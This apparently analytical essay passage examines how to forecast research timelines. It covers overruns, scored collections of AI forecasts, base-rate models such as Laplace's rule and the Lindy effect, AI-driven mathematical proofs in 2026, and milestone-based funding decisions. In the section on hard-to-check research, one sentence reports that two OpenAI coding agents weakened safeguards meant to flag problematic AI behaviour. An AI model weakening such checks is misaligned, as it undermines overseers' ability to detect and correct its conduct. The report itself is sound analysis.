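Past overruns in one field are a reasonable guide to another if the main cause is researchers' optimism. They are a poor guide if the main cause is the hidden difficulty of each problem, because the difficulty of confining a plasma is unrelated to the difficulty of translating Russian. The case histories suggest that both causes matter, so readers can use an average overrun ratio to tell that a date is probably too early, but not by how much.

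Researchers' comparisons may be more useful than their predicted completion dates. The students and programmers could tell longer tasks from shorter ones, and the medical investigators had some idea which treatments would work. Asking a team which of two subproblems will take longer might therefore be more informative for a funder than asking when the team will solve either one. But nobody in these studies compared open problems, and the investigators had almost no ability to predict which trials would finish on time.

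AI could also make past durations overestimate how long future work will take. If a whole agenda went twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic's model development, the speedup would cancel an overrun ratio of 2. But METR's estimate comes mostly from well-defined tasks with clear answers, and the hardest part of an open problem is often working out what the task is.

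## Large collections of forecasts and how they scored

The students, programmers and medical investigators forecast their own work. Other researchers have collected published forecasts about whole fields, especially AI, and checked how they turned out. Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too pessimistic, though people often cite the record of published forecasts as proof that experts are too optimistic.

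### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The best-known collection comes from the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), where two researchers searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

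Forecasters' dates for human-level AI commonly differed by fifty years. About a third of the forecasts put it 16 to 25 years away. Cynics say this is because a date about twenty years off makes the work sound relevant, but the forecaster's career will probably be over before anyone can check. An innocent explanation is that someone who thinks AI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year should always say it is as likely as not to arrive within 20 years.

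Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 predicted that AI would arrive within five years of their own expected death, so the theory has little support.

The most quoted result from Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates for human-level AI. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced this result to a misread spreadsheet. The column taken to identify experts recorded whether a forecast relied on expert intuition instead of a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups because they had given reasons for some forecasts but not others. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and noted that Grace had found the mistake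 because the data were public.

AI Impacts and Armstrong sorted the forecasters by occupation and found that the groups' predictions differed considerably. The median dates below come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, and the percentages come from an analysis Armstrong added to Grace's post.

| Group | Median date, forecasts since 2000 | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts over 75 years ahead |
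|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 2033 | 54 percent | 8 percent |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27 percent | 23 percent |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47 percent | 20 percent |
| Others | 2101 | 13 percent | 50 percent |

Armstrong called these data "incredibly sparse", but they are enough to show that the collection's overall average depends on whose forecasts it includes. Grace (2015) had already warned of this in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*

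Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts by individuals from the collection and found that 46 of them, about 70 percent, came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had close ties to both the futurists and the website that published most of the interviews, so its searchers probably collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. People who read and argue with each other tend to arrive at similar dates, so the collection contains far fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. It is also weak evidence of what most AI researchers believed.

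### Scores for older technology forecasts

Most of the AI dates were still in the future in 2012, so nobody could score them. Forecasts about other technologies have had more time to come due. Muehlhauser looked for a good study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and didn't find one. Old forecasts were often too vague to score and rarely included probabilities. He also found few comparisons with a simple method, such as extending a trend line, so it was hard to tell whether a correct forecast had required skill.

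Existing studies report very different success rates. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine characteristics of forecasts and found that only the method and the number of years ahead clearly affected accuracy. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five 1990s sources, including an adventure novel.

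| Study | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 1 to 10 | Right date, give or take 30 percent of the years ahead | 38 to 39 percent |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The same | 14 percent |
| Albright, computers and communication | 33 | A good prediction that came true, in the view of eight experts | About 80 percent |
| Albright, other fields | 33 | The same | Below about 50 percent |
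| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | A tested, commercial or experimental system existed in any country | "Quite high" |

Much of the difference comes from the standards for counting a forecast as a success. Under the 30 percent rule, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds only if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020, so a technology that arrived fifteen years early counted as a success. Their method is useful to an army that wants to know what it might face, but it can't show whether forecasters were too cautious.

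Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Her team could establish what had happened for only 435. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for ten. Events were as likely to come before the forecast date as after it, which is direct evidence against a general bias towards optimism.

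However, Muehlhauser, who had ordered the study, warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. The team treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 document described the antennas that would be tracking spacecraft in 1985. The antennas were already in place in 1972, so the team recorded a 13-year error, even though the description may have been accurate.

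In some studies, accuracy falls less on longer-range forecasts than people suppose. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of forecasts from political experts, and others often cite his finding that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance after about five years. But the experts were not very accurate even one or two years ahead, and by Muehlhauser's account of the scores, they did only slightly worse on longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years. The gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies grew from about 15 to 16 percentage points, and the share of the variation in outcomes that the experts predicted fell from about 16 to 13 percent.

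### Why the failures people remember are optimistic

Suppose that a goal will take 40 years, and that forecasters' dates are spread evenly over the next 80. Half the dates are too early and half are too late. After 20 years, a quarter of the dates have passed, all of them too early. A forecast of 70 years is as wrong as a forecast of 10, but nobody can tell yet. Anyone who studies failed forecasts about fusion power will therefore find only forecasts that were too optimistic, even if just as many physicists are too pessimistic.

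This asymmetry disappears once the goal is reached, but by then people have usually lost interest in the old forecasts. Missed deadlines attract attention, but few people go back to criticize a forecast of 2060 for a machine that arrived in 2025.

Fame distorts the record further, because bold forecasts attract attention. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the "loudest" predictions about AI, had settled five by August 2026, and only one had come true. In a blog post, Luu scored well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent, Michio Kaku's at 3 percent and Patrick Dixon's at 10 percent. An admirer had credited Kurzweil with 86 percent on the same list of predictions, so scores can vary as much between scorers as between forecasters.

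Luu found better records among people with deep knowledge of a subject, such as a software engineer who was right half the time. But Luu picked these people from memory and admits this could bias the comparison. Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) used a broader sample of American predictions and found that expertise in the subject made no difference to accuracy. Fewer than half of those predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so.

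Famous forecasts from the early years of AI differed widely from ordinary opinion in the field. MIRI's collection has six forecasts from before 1980, and all six put human-level AI less than 30 years away, the median for the collection. AI Impacts calculates that there was less than a 2 percent chance of this if early and late forecasters were equally optimistic. But the median answer in Michie's 1972 poll of researchers was 50 years, longer than in most recent surveys. The poll included more than ten times as many people, so it is better evidence of what the field thought, at least by the early 1970s.

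### Researchers who expected too little

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the answers in 2023 and found no consistent bias. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The researchers had correctly expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023.

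Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers. When Alexander wrote, nine milestones had come early and none late. This result has the opposite selection problem to the famous failures, because the earliest median date in the new survey was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late.

Other details show more clearly that the researchers were too cautious. They had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10 percent chance of arriving as soon as they did. With 32 milestones, we would expect about three such surprises at most. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, they expected a program to beat top poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away.

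Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for an easy, medium or hard problem. The second survey came six years after the first, and its typical date was three years later, so respondents were partly repeating the same number of years from the present. The wording of a question could also change the answer by decades. In 2016 the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but when Grace asked about every occupation it was 2138.

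Mathematics produced the largest error. The 2016 researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and the 2022 group expected it in 2037. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward) was about 2054. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

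### Forecasting tournaments and recent scores

Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines and scores its users' forecasts. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks (standard tests) and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so overall the forecasts were neither too high nor too low.

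About 70 percent of the forecasts beat a guess that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely, which is a low standard. The forecasters did worse than Metaculus users usually do on questions with numerical answers. They did no worse when forecasting about two years ahead than when forecasting less than a year ahead.

At the end of 2024, 421 people began making forecasts for 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results. Half of the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, a far more bullish view than the public's. Todd's article covers later forecasts by him and others, including superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events.

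| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard maths problems, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Score on Cybench, hacking contests, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
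| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32 percent | 94 percent by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contests, end of 2026 | Todd | 23 percent | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was lower than the AI Digest survey's, even though he made it months later, in August 2025, and for a target date one year after the survey's. His forecast was still higher than those of most others on his panel.

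He blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how fast a test score rises once it starts doubling. If a score begins at 2 percent and doubles every six months, it reaches 32 percent after two years, and half of that comes in the last six months. Someone who sees it go from 2 to 4 percent and expects two more points every six months would predict only 10 percent.

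Forecasters erred in different directions. Todd judges that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months generally took six to 18. AI Digest participants predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth so far.

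These recent scores are also correlated. The same few AI models set the records on every benchmark and earned most of the revenue, so one unexpected acceleration was enough to make dozens of forecasts too low at once. The scores are strong evidence that forecasters missed this acceleration, but much weaker evidence that they will keep forecasting too low.

### When experts are too optimistic

Experts' forecasts are not consistently too optimistic. Mullins found no overall bias in either direction, the 2016 survey was balanced, and later forecasts of AI were mostly too cautious. Experts might still be too optimistic in particular circumstances, but we would need to say which.

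The bias might depend on the period. Forecasters tend to assume that progress will continue at about its recent pace, so they are too optimistic when it slows and too pessimistic when it speeds up. This explanation fits both the founders of AI, who extrapolated from a few quick successes, and the surveys of the 2020s. But it's of limited use to a funder, who would have to know that the pace was about to change to know which correction to make.

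Armstrong and Sotala suggested instead that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", progress that comes from a lot of money and hard work, and bad at predicting insight. The high score for computing in Albright's study supports this view, since steady improvements in chips drove much of the progress in computing. So does the advantage of trend-based forecasts over expert opinion. But the Metaculus forecasters overestimated the growth of computing power, which is close to pure grind. Some of those questions, though, concerned supercomputers that have little to do with AI.

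People also can't always tell beforehand which kind of problem they have. Armstrong and Sotala's main example of insight was the proof of a famous mathematical conjecture, but Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but larger models and more training closed it much sooner than he thought. Scale therefore helped solve problems that had seemed to need human insight. The distinction is a better guide to the size of an error than to its direction.

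Whether forecasters are judging their own work is a better guide to the direction of their errors. The students and medical investigators were too optimistic about their own projects, and the company leaders were somewhat too optimistic about theirs. Surveyed researchers, most of whom were judging other people's work, expected too little. The errors can differ in direction because a field has more chances to succeed than any one team. If ten independent teams each have a 10 percent chance of reaching a goal in five years, a team that expects to succeed is probably wrong, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 65 percent.

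The evidence for this explanation is patchy. Futurists gave dates as early as AGI researchers did, though they had no project of their own to defend. Some researchers may have chosen to work on AGI because they already thought it was close. No study here collected forecasts from the same people about both their own project and their field, which would be the obvious test.

If the explanation is right, alignment researchers could be affected by both errors at once. Suppose a team expects to finish its method in eight years, and a survey of AI researchers puts dangerous systems 12 years away, so the team seems to have four years to spare. If it overruns by the same proportion as the thesis students did, it will need almost 13 years, and the systems may arrive sooner than the survey predicted.

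## Turning years without success into a probability

Surveys and tournaments collect people's opinions about how hard a problem is. A cruder method is to estimate the probability of success only from how much time or work has been spent without it. This method can't distinguish a promising agenda from a hopeless one of the same age, but the calculation takes a few minutes and is a useful check on any predicted date for a solution.

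### Laplace's rule and Davidson's correction

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes a method that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white, putting each ball back before the next draw. If every possible share of black balls was equally likely at the start and the first n draws are all white, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). This formula is called the rule of succession. If each year of research counts as a draw and success as a black ball, a goal that people have pursued without success for 70 years has a 1 in 72 chance of success next year, or about 1.4 percent.

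The rule gives a new agenda a 50 percent chance of success in its first year, which is absurd. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) lets the forecaster choose a more sensible starting figure. If the chance in the first year is 1 in 300, the same reasoning lowers it to 1 in 370 after 70 years of failure. That is a drop of less than a fifth, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the starting figure.

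Davidson used this method to estimate the chance that someone would build AGI by 2036. His central estimate was about 8 percent, with plausible alternatives from 1 to 18 percent depending on choices such as when the research began, whether to count trials in years, researcher-years or computing power, and how likely AGI is to be impossible. In late 2026, 8 percent looks much too low. The model leaves out what AI systems can already do, so it gives the same answer after a decade of rapid progress as after a decade of stagnation.

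### Difficulty spread over orders of magnitude

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt proposed a model based on effort instead of years. It defines a problem's difficulty as the amount of work needed to solve it. When people don't know even the order of magnitude of that difficulty, he suggests treating each tenfold range as equally likely, so a problem is as likely to need between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 10,000. As a rough test, he suggests using the model when people would put no more than about 30 percent probability on any single tenfold range before work begins.

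Let b be the largest difficulty that seems plausible, and let x be the effort that researchers have already spent without success. Their work has ruled out every difficulty below x, so the tenfold ranges between x and b share the whole probability. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches k times x is

ln k / ln(b/x).

Suppose a small field has spent 100 researcher-years on a goal without success, and nobody thinks it could take more than 100,000. Raising the total to 1,000 multiplies the effort by 10, and b/x is 1,000, so the chance of success is ln 10 / ln 1,000, or one third. This is because there are three tenfold ranges between 100 and 100,000, and the next 900 researcher-years cover one of them.

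Doubling the effort, from 100 to 200 researcher-years, has a 10 percent chance of success, which matches Kwa's baseline for tractability. The two ideas are linked because Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, based his quantitative version of tractability on a model of this kind. The model also implies diminishing returns. After 100 researcher-years without success, one more has about a 0.14 percent chance of bringing it, compared with about 0.02 percent after 1,000.

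### Goals that may be out of reach

The formula assumes that the goal is reachable, and some goals aren't. Suppose there are 100 goals that look equally promising, of which 20 are unreachable. The other 80 take between 1 and 100,000 researcher-years to reach, with 16 in each of the five tenfold ranges. After 100 researcher-years on each goal, researchers have reached 32. Of the 68 that remain, 48 are reachable, so the chance that a remaining goal is reachable has fallen from 80 percent to about 71 percent. Researchers will reach 16 more in the next 900 researcher-years on each, so the chance of reaching a remaining goal by 1,000 researcher-years is 16 out of 68, or about 24 percent.

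Failure is strong evidence that a goal is impossible only if we would have expected success by then. Most of the reachable goals would have taken more than a hundred researcher-years, so failing for that long did little to show that this goal was impossible.

The answer also depends on b, which is usually a guess.

| Largest plausible difficulty, in researcher-years | Chance of success by 1,000, if the goal is certainly reachable | The same, with a 20 percent prior chance that it is unreachable |
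|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 percent | 33 percent |
| 100,000 | 33 percent | 24 percent |
| 1 million | 25 percent | 18 percent |
| 1 billion | 14 percent | 11 percent |

Between the first row and the last, b grows by a factor of 100,000, but the chance of success falls only by a factor of about three. So a funder with a very rough idea of b can still get a usable answer.

What researchers know about the solution can matter more. Cotton-Barratt describes a problem that requires 1,000 units of routine work plus a puzzle of unknown difficulty. Nobody can solve it with fewer than 1,000 units, whatever probability the formula gives. Fusion power is like this, because someone has to build the power station. In the opposite case, people know a slow method that is sure to work, so much of the probability falls at the amount of work that method requires. He also points out that researchers can often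 see that success isn't close. Spending another $100 on fusion today will not produce a power station today, although the formula gives it a tiny chance.

### Why a receding date can be honest

Forecasts that keep putting fusion power thirty years away could be good forecasts, though people joke about them and take them as proof that the forecasters are incompetent or promoting fusion. Ord discusses the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things that have lasted longer to go on lasting longer. In the simplest case, survival follows a power law with exponent 1. Of the problems still unsolved after t years, half remain unsolved after 2t years, a third after 3t and a quarter after 4t. The median time remaining therefore always equals the time already spent.

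Suppose 64 goals of this kind are all unmet after 30 years, and a forecaster gives each an even chance of being met within 30 more. By year 60, researchers have met 32 of them. The forecaster now gives each of the rest an even chance within 60 more years, and by year 120 researchers have met another 16. The forecaster then says 120 more years, and by year 240 researchers have met half of the remaining 16. The forecaster has been too optimistic three times in a row about the eight that are left, and those are the goals people joke about. If the yearly chance of success were constant, the median wait would stay at 30 years. Under the power law, the wait grows as years pass without success, so the forecast date recedes even faster.

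The estimated time remaining can grow with each year of failure even if the problem isn't getting harder. Ord shows that this happens when the yearly chance of success is constant but unknown, as with Laplace's urn, because each failure is evidence that the chance was low all along.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same rule by assuming that we encounter a thing at a random moment in its life, so there is an even chance that it is less than halfway through. On a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, he used this reasoning to predict that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. In 1993 he applied a wider, 95 percent interval to the 44 plays then running on Broadway. By 2016, 42 had closed, all of them within the interval.

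Such successes are less impressive than they sound. Caves (2000) notes in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott gave the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, between 3.15 and 4,800 more years, an interval so wide that anyone could succeed with it. The same rule implies a 5 percent chance that *Nature* will last more than another 2,337 years, which seems too high.

Ord adds that the estimate is always calibrated but often inaccurate. If we guessed that everyone alive would live as long again as they already had, we would give a toddler two more years and an 80-year-old another 80. Half of the guesses would be too high and half too low, but hardly any would be close. An actuary's table is much more accurate because it uses what we know about how long people live. A good reference class, if one exists, improves the estimate for a research agenda in the same way.

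The choice between models of ignorance matters more than the choice of b. If we apply the exponent-1 power law to effort instead of time, 100 researcher-years of failure imply a 90 percent chance of success by 1,000 researcher-years, compared with one third in Cotton-Barratt's model. Gott starts from the same even spread over orders of magnitude, but then reduces the probability of very long totals, because a random moment would be unlikely to fall so near their beginning. That step makes little sense for a funder who has followed an agenda since its first year, or who picked it because it is old. Laplace's version also favours early success, since it assumes that a yearly chance between 50 and 51 percent is as likely as one between 0 and 1 percent. For hard research problems, one third is easier to defend than 90 percent.

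### From effort to dates

To convert a chance of success by 1,000 researcher-years into a chance of success by a given date, you have to assume a rate of work. The field in the example has a one-third chance of success in the next 900 researcher-years, however quickly it completes them. If it keeps ten researchers, that takes 90 years. If it starts with ten and doubles every year, it takes about six and a half years, with 630 researcher-years completed in the first six years and the rest during the seventh.

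Growth of this kind can remove the Lindy effect. Ord finds that some form of it survives even if the yearly chance of success rises steadily, but not if the chance rises exponentially. If a field has failed for 50 years with a handful of researchers and their number now doubles every year, we should not expect another 50 years of failure. The calculation assumes that new researchers are as useful as the old ones. The example requires 640 of them by the seventh year, and many would probably duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiment to finish.

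### How long conjectures stood

Mathematical conjectures are a reference class of problems with clear start and end dates. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The analysis counted conjectures still open in 2020 as having lasted at least until then. Half of the conjectures were resolved within about 117 years, and the data fitted a constant chance of resolution of about 0.6 percent a year.

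Because the chance was constant, there was no Lindy effect, and a conjecture that had stood for 200 years was as likely to be resolved the next year as one that had stood for 20. This is surprising, because the easy conjectures should be resolved first, leaving the hard ones. One explanation is that conjectures resolved quickly never become famous enough for Wikipedia. The growing number of mathematicians may also have offset the increasing difficulty of the conjectures that remained. Bergal warns that remembered conjectures are a biased sample, and suggests using the figures as a starting point for theoretical problems in AI only to the extent that these resemble mathematics. For such a problem, the figures imply about a 6 percent chance of a solution within ten years.

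Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. At the start of 2026, AI Impacts' constant rate and Laplace's rule, applied to 166 years without a resolution, both gave the hypothesis a 0.6 percent chance of being resolved that year.

### The proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified all 17 million lines.

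Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. It was the second Millennium Prize problem to be solved in three months. Six of the seven were open when the year began. If each of the six had an independent 0.6 percent chance of being solved in a given year, two or more would be solved in the same year only about once in 2,000 years, so the old base rate had clearly stopped applying.

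Forecasters had partly adjusted from the old rate, which implies only about a 3 percent chance that any of five problems would be solved over a full twelve months. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

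Visible progress was a poor guide too. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new result about prime numbers in the process. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", but the proof came three months later.

AI could have made the base rate unreliable by supplying far more effort per year. A rate per researcher-year might then still hold, and only the dates would change. Torres (2026) collects some evidence for this in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person writing ten pages every working day would need about a century to produce that much.

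Alternatively, AI may make certain steps easier than they were for people. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which is more than any one person is likely to master. OpenAI also released hundreds of results in October, most of which reportedly took a single prompt. If those problems were open because they needed an unusual combination of knowledge, decades of human failure were weak evidence of how hard they would be for a machine.

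Both explanations are probably partly right, and nobody has converted the machines' work into researcher-years to separate them. The lists of solved problems also leave out those that AI tried and failed to solve, so they don't give a new base rate. In mathematics, how long people have failed to solve a problem is now a poor guide to how much longer it will take.

### How much faster is other research?

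Proving theorems is an unusual kind of research. OpenAI's November figures cover its own AI research, which mixes programming, experiments and judgement. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

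OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so the increase isn't a clean measure of ability. A success rate on tasks also can't be converted directly into the speed of a whole agenda, because that speed depends on how much work people still have to do. Suppose agents do half of the 900 researcher-years of work instantly, and ten people do the rest at their old pace. The work then takes 45 years instead of 90. If agents do 90 percent, it takes nine years, and if they do 99 percent, it takes less than one.

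In OpenAI's case, that part is mostly planning and judgement. OpenAI wrote in September that people still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that agents rarely did high-level planning and that people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

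Benchmarks can hide this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time inside companies with the length implied by METR's benchmark trend. The benchmark-based length was 33 times the internal figure for OpenAI and 41 times the one for Google. Part of the gap may arise because researchers give agents messier tasks than benchmarks contain, but a research agenda consists of messy tasks. Anyone who shortens the time implied by an old base rate in proportion to benchmark scores will therefore expect results too soon.

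### Research whose results are hard to check

When a computer can check the answer, AI can try thousands of approaches without people having to follow any of them. Mathematicians accepted that the Riemann hypothesis was proved before anyone understood the proof. People still have to work through an ordinary manuscript. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, but mathematicians were still working through it four days later.

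Formal checking can also speed up work on known results. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can verify. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year project to do the same.

Even in Lean, though, people have to make sure the computer is checking the right claim. The Lean and Mathlib communities' first criterion was that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, and experts had vetted it carefully. That statement is short, and mathematicians agree on its meaning. Nobody has a comparable definition of an aligned AI system, so a flawless proof could still establish the wrong property.

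The difficulty of recognising success affects the probability models as well as the speed of research. Cotton-Barratt's update on failure works only if researchers would know when they had succeeded. A team that wrongly believes it has aligned a model will stop too early, and one that can't tell may keep working after it has succeeded.

Some alignment research has checkable results, such as ARC's attempt to beat random sampling and the tests of neuron descriptions. These subproblems may gain nearly as much from AI as mathematics does. Judging whether their solutions together make a system safe is slower, and people may be reluctant to delegate it to AI. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in an October incident report that two of its own coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

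OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will also be an automated alignment researcher. By its own tally, its staff and agents did 77 percent more safety and alignment work in September than in January, but the company attributes the increase to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of a security incident. Forecasters can count the increase as extra effort in their models, but it is not evidence that each researcher-year now achieves more.

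If alignment research is harder to check than research that makes AI more capable, it could fall behind even if both speed up. Suppose people must do 30 percent of alignment work by hand but only 5 percent of capabilities work. If the rest were automated and instant, alignment research would go about 3 times as fast as before and capabilities research 20 times as fast.

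## How funders and research teams use milestones

The number of years researchers have worked on a goal without success is weak evidence about how close they are. Funders can get better evidence by agreeing on milestones with the researchers and checking whether the researchers reach them. A milestone is informative only if researchers are more likely to reach it if their agenda is tractable.

### Updating on a milestone

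Suppose a funder thinks there is a 40 percent chance that an agenda is tractable. (Tractability is a matter of degree, but treating it as yes or no simplifies the arithmetic.) The team proposes a milestone that it would have an 80 percent chance of reaching if the agenda is tractable and a 30 percent chance if it isn't.

Among 100 such agendas, 40 are tractable, and 32 of those reach the milestone. Of the 60 intractable ones, 18 reach it. So 32 of the 50 agendas that reach the milestone are tractable, and success should raise the funder's estimate of the chance that an agenda is tractable from 40 to 64 percent. Of the 50 that miss, eight are tractable, so a miss should lower the estimate to 16 percent.

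The table compares this milestone with an easier one and a harder one.

| Milestone | Reached if tractable | Reached if intractable | Estimate if met | Estimate if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 80 percent | 30 percent | 64 percent | 16 percent |
| Nearly certain | 95 percent | 90 percent | 41 percent | 25 percent |
| Very hard | 20 percent | 1 percent | 93 percent | 35 percent |

A team that reaches a nearly certain milestone can report a success, but the funder learns almost nothing about whether the agenda is tractable. Reaching a very hard milestone is strong evidence of tractability, while missing it provides little evidence either way. A funder looking for a reason to stop therefore needs a milestone that tractable agendas rarely miss. To justify expanding, the funder needs one that intractable agendas rarely reach.

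In most research, someone has to guess these percentages. Writing them down beforehand at least stops people from deciding, after missing a milestone, that it never mattered.

### Stages in drug development

Drug companies can estimate a new drug's chances from the thousands of earlier drugs that went through the same stages. Phase I checks safety in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on many more patients. The company then applies for approval. Instrument Business Outlook reports an analysis of 4,451 drugs from 835 firms between 2003 and 2011. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

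| Stage | Chance of approval on entering | Chance of passing | Eventual failures that pass anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 10.4 percent | 64.5 percent | 60 percent |
| Phase II | 16.2 percent | 32.4 percent | 19 percent |
| Phase III | 50.0 percent | 60.1 percent | 20 percent |
| Regulators' review | 83.2 percent | 83.2 percent | None |

Of 1,000 drugs that enter Phase I, 645 pass but only 104 win approval. This means that 60 percent of the drugs that eventually fail (541 of 896) pass Phase I first. Passing Phase I is therefore weak evidence that a drug will succeed, although the phase is still necessary to protect patients. Passing Phase II, by contrast, triples the chance of approval.

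Even these percentages go out of date. Chancellor (2024), who works for the company that sells the data, writes that success rates have declined since that analysis. The figures also can't show how many abandoned drugs would have worked. According to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*, a drug usually leaves a phase because the company advances or suspends it, and companies sometimes suspend drugs for commercial reasons.

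### DARPA's exams

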